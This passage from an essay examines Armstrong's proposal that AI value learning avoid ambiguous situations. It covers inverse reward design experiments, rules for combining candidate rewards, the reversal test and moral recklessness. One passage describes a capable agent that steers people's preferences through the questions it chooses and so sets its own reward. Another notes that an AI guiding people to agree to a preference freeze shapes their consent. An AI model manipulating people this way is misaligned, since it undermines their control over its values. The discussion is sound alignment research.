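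The robot infers Alice's true reward by considering which ones would have made the reward she wrote a good choice for her test ground. It assumes that the probability of her writing a given reward rises exponentially with how well the resulting behaviour there scores under her true reward. A true reward that penalizes lava and one that ignores it explain her choice equally well, because no path in the test ground crosses lava, so the robot stays uncertain about lava but fairly sure about grass. It then samples a set of candidate rewards and plans for the worst of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoided averaging the candidates because planning for an average is the same as planning for one reward function, which discards the uncertainty the robot has worked out.

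The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava, 66.5 per cent dirt and 28.5 per cent grass. In the two simpler versions, the robot's sensors gave a separate reading for each type of ground. In one of these, which is very close to splintering, two sensors always agreed in training, but at test time one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The cautious robot headed for a square that both sensors identified as the target.

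In the harder versions, the robot saw only 50 numbers for each square, with no indicator for lava. The written reward was +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and in one version the robot estimated it from 1,000 examples of those three. The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. Every method did much worse when a classifier had first sorted the squares into the three known types, because the classifier could label lava as "target".

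This experiment tests a mechanism related to Armstrong's rule, not the rule itself. The researchers know that lava is bad and test whether the robot acts sensibly without knowing it. In Armstrong's cases, there may be no right answer to know. Armstrong also assumes that the reward is known but the meaning of its features has become unclear, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the reward itself is unknown. They point out that a robot that avoids whatever is new will also avoid good things, such as a giant pot of gold, and both approaches share this drawback.

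Asking can reduce that loss. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) had the agent ask its designer to choose between reward functions, selecting the comparisons it expected to be most informative about the true reward function. This did substantially better than the 2017 method in test environments. Theoretical work also supports asking. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) extended a standard theory of rational choice to agents who refine their values, and proved a theorem on the value of doing so that parallels the classic theorem on the value of factual information.

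Asking people questions works best when they have a preference they haven't yet expressed. If the preference itself is underdefined, Armstrong argues, more feedback isn't enough. An agent that knows people well may foresee that one question would lead them to value consent and another to value freedom. By choosing the question, it would choose its own reward and get people to approve it. Armstrong suggests training the agent on examples of manipulative and honest questions, but he expects that a sufficiently capable agent could predict and steer that training too. It would then have to extend human values by its own judgement, perhaps with an extra layer of caution at the end. This is a strong practical reason to avoid situations like willing slavery until people have made up their minds about them.

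### Averaging or assuming the worst

Once the agent has found the ambiguity, its choice still depends heavily on its method, as the earlier example of the robots and servants shows. The robots always score 1.1, and the middle row shows the servants' average minus a default penalty of 0.3.

| How the agent scores the servants | Bonus of 0.7 | Choice | Bonus of 1.0 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.2 | Servants | 1.5 | Servants |
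| Average minus penalty | 0.9 | Robots | 1.2 | Servants |
| Minimum | 0.7 | Robots | 1.0 | Robots |

An agent that uses the average chooses the servants once the bonus passes 0.6. The threshold is 0.9 for the penalised average and 1.1 for the minimum, so even an agent that uses the minimum can choose the servants if the bonus is large enough. But the minimum is very sensitive to which candidates the agent includes. If a third candidate scored the servants at −5 before the bonus, an agent using the minimum would reject them until the bonus passed 6.1, however improbable that candidate was. With a weight of 1 per cent, the same candidate would lower the average by only about 0.055.

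The minimum also depends on where each candidate puts its zero. For this reason, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had to pick a point of comparison when planning for the worst case. Suppose the bonus is 0.7 and the agent measures everything relative to the servants, so that they score 0 by both candidates. The robots then score −0.6 on consent and +0.4 on freedom, so their minimum is −0.6 and the agent picks the servants. If it measures relative to the robots instead, the servants have the negative minimum and the agent picks the robots. In the lava experiments, the best point of comparison was the average behaviour from training, which roughly means judging new options against familiar ones. Averaging the candidates avoids the problem, because moving a candidate's zero changes every option by the same amount.

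In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong defends averaging by arguing that anyone who prefers the minimum must have some reason to think the average will go wrong. They can then ask how bad that failure would be and how much they would give up to avoid it, and build the answers into the candidates. A well-built mixture should therefore do at least as well as the minimum, and it can also weigh the danger against other gains. Armstrong calls this argument "not fully proven".

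Armstrong describes a case in which an agent that maximises the minimum would behave terribly. Suppose something that may be necessary for a good world has already fallen below its safe level. The agent would give up almost everything else of value for a tiny chance of restoring it. But he allows that people might be too clever when they try to account for all their preferences, and that a cruder rule could then be safer in practice. In his work on reward splintering, he would start an AI with a deliberately over-cautious method, such as a smoothed version of the minimum, and let it move to something better suited as it learns how fragile human values are.

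Axiom A is closer to the mixture than to the minimum, because it puts a finite penalty on ambiguity. Armstrong's argument explains why a finite penalty is better than a veto if the designers know roughly how large it should be. The argument doesn't establish whether 0.3 is right, and in this example a penalty of 0.05 would have allowed the servants at either bonus.

A commenter objected that the argument fails against an opponent, such as an enemy who has laid a limited number of mines on ground a vehicle has to cross, in places the driver can't predict. Suppose there are two roads, one mine, and an enemy who can foresee any fixed choice. Always taking the same road means hitting the mine, while tossing a coin halves the risk. But for any fixed estimate of where the mine is, tossing a coin is never better than taking the road that looks safer. It is better only if the driver judges each plan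 by the worst place the mine could be, which is the reasoning behind the minimum.

This objection is good when someone is trying to defeat the agent. It applies less directly to Armstrong's examples, such as the willing slaves, because nobody designed those situations to trick an AI. But an optimiser that searches for high scores will tend to find the situations where its candidates are wrong, as Demski's critique of mixtures implies, which is a little like having an opponent. Taking the minimum over the candidates helps there only if at least one of them is right.

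### Concept extrapolation

By 2022 Armstrong was working at Aligned AI on concept extrapolation, his remedy for splintering. On AXRP he described a benchmark of face pictures in which every smiling person has the word "happy" written across the image and every other person has "sad". The AI is then shown smiling faces marked "sad" and unsmiling faces marked "happy". It should notice that expression and text no longer match and produce several candidates for what its reward meant. Like the lava experiments, this tests only part of the 2019 rule, because it leaves open whether the AI should avoid making such pictures.

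Armstrong learned from the work where the candidates come from. In a still simpler task, each image has one digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any curve of either digit is enough to classify the images. The AI can learn that top and bottom are the useful division only from unlabelled images that pair a zero with a one. Similarly, an AI that had never encountered or imagined a willing slave would have little reason to separate consent from freedom.

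The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked whether this made splintering endless. The Bitcoin blockchain grows longer nearly every day, so the meaning of any concept could in principle reverse at the next length. For example, Filan might want a high bank balance until the chain reaches a certain length and a low one afterwards. Armstrong agreed that splintering happens constantly, but he would ignore a reversal unless something in a person's behaviour or preferences hinted at it. That seems right for blockchains, though it relies on human judgement about which changes are relevant.

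For the remaining candidates, he suggested a cautious combination such as adding their logarithms, which penalizes a very low score from any one of them. This rule treats the servants much as the default penalty does. It narrowly rejects them at a bonus of 0.7, because their scores multiply to 1.19 (1.7 × 0.7) and the robots' scores multiply to 1.21 (1.1 × 1.1), but it accepts them at a bonus of 1.0. Armstrong called conservative combination "more a placeholder than a full method", and accepted that it fails when candidates score outcomes in opposite ways, because no compromise is then possible.

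Armstrong also returned to the idea of avoiding ambiguous situations. He said human rights have been fairly easy to extend, partly because the line between humans and other animals is so clear. That line would blur if Neanderthals lived among us in large numbers or chimpanzees had good language. People could then draw the boundary more widely, or they could say "let's not create or not allow the existence of these edge cases". Not creating them follows his 2019 rule. Not allowing them goes further, and would threaten any Neanderthals who already existed.

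## Whether the rule favours the present too much

In *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*, Armstrong defended the status quo bias of axiom A as prudence in defining a person's values. But people tend to prefer whatever they already have, and can easily mistake that preference for prudence.

### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect the mistake. Their evidence includes a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. The survey offered six combinations of reliability and price. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3 per cent chose to keep it and 5.8 per cent chose high reliability.

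Suppose someone thinks that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall. Bostrom and Ord ask whether lowering it would be good. A person who rejects both changes believes that the present level is better than the levels on either side of it. Few levels can have that property, so the person should explain why the present one does. If they can't, we should suspect bias.

A second version of the test starts with a poison in the water supply that causes mild brain damage. A gene therapy offsets the damage, and surely people should take it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone cleverer than they were before it arrived. It would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this. Anyone who agrees has accepted the same enhancement they would have refused if there had never been any poison.

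Axiom A is clearly open to the objection that it favours the present too much, because it penalises departures from familiar moral conditions in every direction. A commenter raised this objection by changing the starting point of Armstrong's examples. Suppose a kindly wizard had created house elves, the servants in the Harry Potter stories, so that they enjoyed servitude and could not understand what freedom would involve. Should we change them? Or suppose we already lived in a happier world where everyone's desires were compatible but nobody could conceive of liberty or prestige. Should we move to a world like ours? If we would leave such worlds as they are, it is hard to explain why we should refuse to enter them. The commenter added that we already shape our children's desires when we bring them up to care about prestige and freedom.

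When the penalty is larger than the difference in value between two worlds, a population's starting point decides which one it chooses. Suppose that, by every standard the two populations share, our world is worth 10 and the contented world 10.3, and that each population finds the other's world ambiguous. With a penalty of 0.5, we score their world at 9.8 and stay in ours, while they score ours at 9.5 and stay in theirs. Without the penalty, both populations would choose the contented world.

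The commenter eventually agreed that these cases are ambiguous and that some status quo bias is justified. They were still confused about why, because the reversal test seemed to imply the opposite.

Bostrom and Ord accept that a defender of the status quo can pass their test. They see no clear benefit in making everyone four inches taller, for example, because clothes, buildings and vehicles suit people's present heights. A defender can also pass by showing that the possible losses from a change outweigh the possible gains. Armstrong takes this position on ambiguous situations, and if he is right about the losses, his bias is justified.

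However, Bostrom and Ord warn that losses may be easier to imagine than gains. They describe a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of modern humans, debating whether to acquire our level of intelligence. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or humour. The example is persuasive about intelligence but less so about values, because we are judging the change that produced us, and contented slaves would presumably call their world a success too.

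The test is also weaker for the kind of change that concerns Armstrong. Bostrom and Ord note that it is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely than a narrow one to contain a local optimum. It also applies only to quantities that can go up or down, and the meaning of slavery isn't obviously one. In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise.

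Some bias towards the status quo may even be rational. *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel, 2015) draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's principle that we have reason to preserve existing valuable things, even when we could replace them with something equal or better. For example, in the Book of Job, God lets Satan destroy Job's family and later gives him ten more children, but Job still has reason to regret losing the first ones. Nebel says the principle only partly defends people who fail the reversal test, because other reasons can outweigh the reason to preserve what exists.

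Cohen's principle supports axiom A more strongly in some cases than in others, although the axiom applies the same default to all of them. The principle gives us a reason to refuse lossy uploads if they would replace existing people. It gives less reason to refuse willing slaves, who could exist alongside everything we value now, and no reason to preserve an injustice.

### Whose values, and at what time

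Armstrong told the commenter that he was trying to capture actual human values, not those that other beings might have. If our values were different, the procedure would give a different result, which would be a loss from our present perspective. This explains why someone who loves liberty need not be impressed by a world where no one has heard of it. But it doesn't justify the penalty, which may not be among the person's actual values.

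The synthesis captures one person's values at one time, so the choice of time can matter a great deal. Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, describes a father in the 1950s who saves for his son's college education but not his daughter's, so she cannot afford to go. If the father later sees his mistake, he should feel guilty, even though many people shared his attitude at the time. An AI that synthesised his values in 1955 would have included that attitude. A later time isn't always better, though. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, asks whether people making decisions for someone with dementia should follow that person's former values or present outlook.

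Armstrong wanted to postpone such choices until the synthesis works, but Axiom A makes this harder, because the date determines which webs of connotations are still intact, and so which situations it penalises. Suppose a man in 1800 thinks of a voter as the male head of a household, who speaks for everyone in it. Votes for women would break up that concept, since a husband and wife could vote for opposing sides, and Axiom A would count this against the change. A meta-preference for respecting his own later reflection could outweigh the penalty, but a man who is sure he has nothing to learn has no such meta-preference. The full penalty then adds to his prejudice, so the override works worst for the people whose values most need revising. This is a serious drawback, though the rule would also have penalised harmful changes, and it is easy to remember only the changes that turned out well.

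The commenter also worried that favouring the status quo might permit only Pareto improvements, which benefit someone and harm nobody. Armstrong replied that his method fixes the moral starting point, not the state of the world. Once the values are in place, an AI could make changes that harm some people for a larger overall gain, and the synthesis itself trades some values against others. This answers the worry, but it makes the starting point matter more, because the AI will measure every later gain by it. *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future* argues that most people would do worse if they locked in their current morals, and would prefer to leave room for moral growth.

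In his companion post of March 2019, *models of preferences in distant situations*, Armstrong described rebellion against the synthesised values as a general problem with such methods. He suggested that people might agree to freeze their preferences under the partial guidance of the AI. Their agreement would make the freeze less of an imposition, but an AI that guides people towards agreeing also influences the consent it relies on.

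### Preventing a being and changing one

Armstrong's reply about the house elves relied on his distinction between creating such beings and changing them. Someone can consistently oppose breeding dogs that struggle to breathe and still take good care of the ones that exist. The distinction also answers much of the commenter's puzzle, because reforming a contented world means overriding the people in it, while declining to create that world overrides nobody. The drawback is that one careless creator can defeat the rule, since a reason against creating the elves is no guide to what to do once they exist.

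The wizard's brainwashed victim is a hard case for this reply. If people may override the victim's new preferences, why may they not override a created slave's? The objector asked why the victim's earlier preferences about their own future should count for more than people's preferences about descendants and other sentient beings. In the objector's view, those preferences about others explain nearly all the opposition to a slave race.

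Armstrong's synthesis need not treat the victim and the house elves alike, because it weighs a person's preferences about house elves and about their own future by how much that person cares about each. The victim had a special claim to decide what happened to their own mind, while a stranger has no similar claim over an elf's. This justifies restoring the victim but not forcibly changing the elves, and it doesn't weaken the case against creating them.

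The wizard also cannot defend himself by pointing out that his victim is now satisfied. Weatherson imagines a pill that gives people preferences certain to be satisfied, such as wanting the United States to have more people than Monaco. It is rational to refuse the pill, because it does nothing for the preferences one has now.

The objector also noted that the answer may depend on how we combine people's preferences, since many slaves might carry a lot of weight. Suppose ten people object to a slave race with a strength of 1 each, and someone creates eleven slaves who each approve with a strength of 1. The sum of their preferences then changes from opposition to approval. Armstrong's synthesis avoids this because it starts with one person, and the slaves' wishes count only as far as that person cares about them. But anyone who later tried to combine many people's values would face the problem,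 which is a good reason to apply the rule before the slaves exist.

### When avoidance is expensive or impossible

In November 2021, Armstrong described situations in which a mistake in either direction could be very harmful. He thought an AI that got most of his earlier examples wrong would probably not cause a huge disaster. Imperfect brain emulations, much like the lossy uploads of his 2019 post, are a harder case. They would end death and might end most suffering. But people might emerge with different personalities, or lose their inner memories over a year and have to look them up as stored images and videos. Axiom A would count against the technology, but people it might have saved would die while others waited for a clearer view of it.

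Waiting does less harm in another of his examples, the repugnant conclusion, which is the claim that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, flourishing one. It follows from total utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by their total well-being. Armstrong would not want us to create the huge population and then discover an argument against the theory that we had missed. The rule is sensible here, because the smaller population would be flourishing while we looked for such arguments.

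He then asked whether we would accept a 1 per cent increase in the risk of human extinction to avoid situations like these, and left the question open. Suppose the future is worth 100 if humanity survives and 0 if it does not, and an ambiguous situation is as good as the alternative apart from the penalty for ambiguity. If the extra risk is one percentage point, avoiding the situation lowers the expected value of the future by 1, so it is worthwhile only if the penalty is greater than 1. If the situation had only a one in ten chance of arising without any effort to avoid it, the penalty would have to be greater than 10. Axiom A does not specify the size of the penalty, so we cannot use it to answer Armstrong's question. It also does not penalise extinction itself, which is terrible but not ambiguous.

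Sometimes every option is ambiguous. Armstrong's favourite example is Abraham Lincoln at the start of the American Civil War. The constitution seemed to rule out secession, but nobody had decided whether a president could prevent it. Lincoln's predecessor held that secession was illegal but that the federal government could not stop it, while Lincoln claimed war powers to do so. Both positions extended the existing precedents, and doing nothing meant adopting one of them. If each option carries the same penalty, subtracting it leaves their order unchanged. Following Axiom A might have led earlier Americans to settle the question before a crisis, but it would not have helped Lincoln choose.

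Designs that respond to uncertainty with caution often have the same limitation. Benjamin Plaut, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, suggests that an uncertain agent should ask for help or take a safe fallback. This is good advice if help can arrive in time or a safe fallback exists. Weatherson observes that public policy rarely offers a safe option. Legislators who ban meat in case eating it is wrong also take a serious moral risk, because they may be restricting people's liberty without sufficient reason.

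### Moral recklessness

Armstrong contrasts prudence with recklessness, but Weatherson denies that moral recklessness is a distinct wrong. He compares two people who each have a safe alternative. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and is fairly sure that an unmarked bottle contains sweetener, but it might be arsenic. Martha has studied the ethics of eating meat and is almost sure, correctly, that eating steak is permissible. Weatherson thinks it would be wrong for Carla to use the bottle but not for Martha to order the steak. Carla would be endangering people who she knows matter. Martha already knows what happens to the cow, so her only reason to give up the steak would be a concern to do whatever morality requires. Weatherson argues that good people care about things like honesty and their friends' welfare, and that a separate concern with rightness is a kind of fetish.

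He also has a logical objection to the simplest principle that would condemn Martha, that it is always wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when another is definitely permissible. If Martha were certain of this principle and aware of her own doubts, she could deduce that eating the steak was wrong. She could then no longer be almost sure that it was permissible, because even the slightest doubt would lead her to certainty that it was wrong. Axiom A avoids this objection because it only imposes a penalty, which other considerations can outweigh, and doesn't imply that anything is wrong. A person can therefore apply the penalty to creating willing slaves while remaining unsure whether creating them is wrong.

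The objection about motives is harder to dismiss, because axiom A penalises ambiguity itself. Someone who refused to create willing slaves only because a concept no longer clearly applied would seem to have missed what matters about slavery. The objection doesn't apply directly, though, because Weatherson is judging what people do, while Armstrong is designing a way to define their values. Weatherson also assumes that there is a correct answer about the steak, and some of Armstrong's cases may not have one.

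Weatherson's concessions suggest a better reason to refuse. He accepts that people can reasonably avoid an act because it might be cowardly or might amount to free-riding. He also accepts that it would be immoral for someone to eat cows if they think that cows may have souls and that killing is wrong because it kills a soul. Similarly, a person could refuse to create willing slaves because doing so might be exploitation, or reject a lossy upload because the copy might not be conscious. Weatherson adds that a small risk of a minor vice is a weak reason that other considerations can easily override. Armstrong wants his penalty to be overridable in the same way, but these reasons also identify what might be bad about the situation, which ambiguity alone does not.
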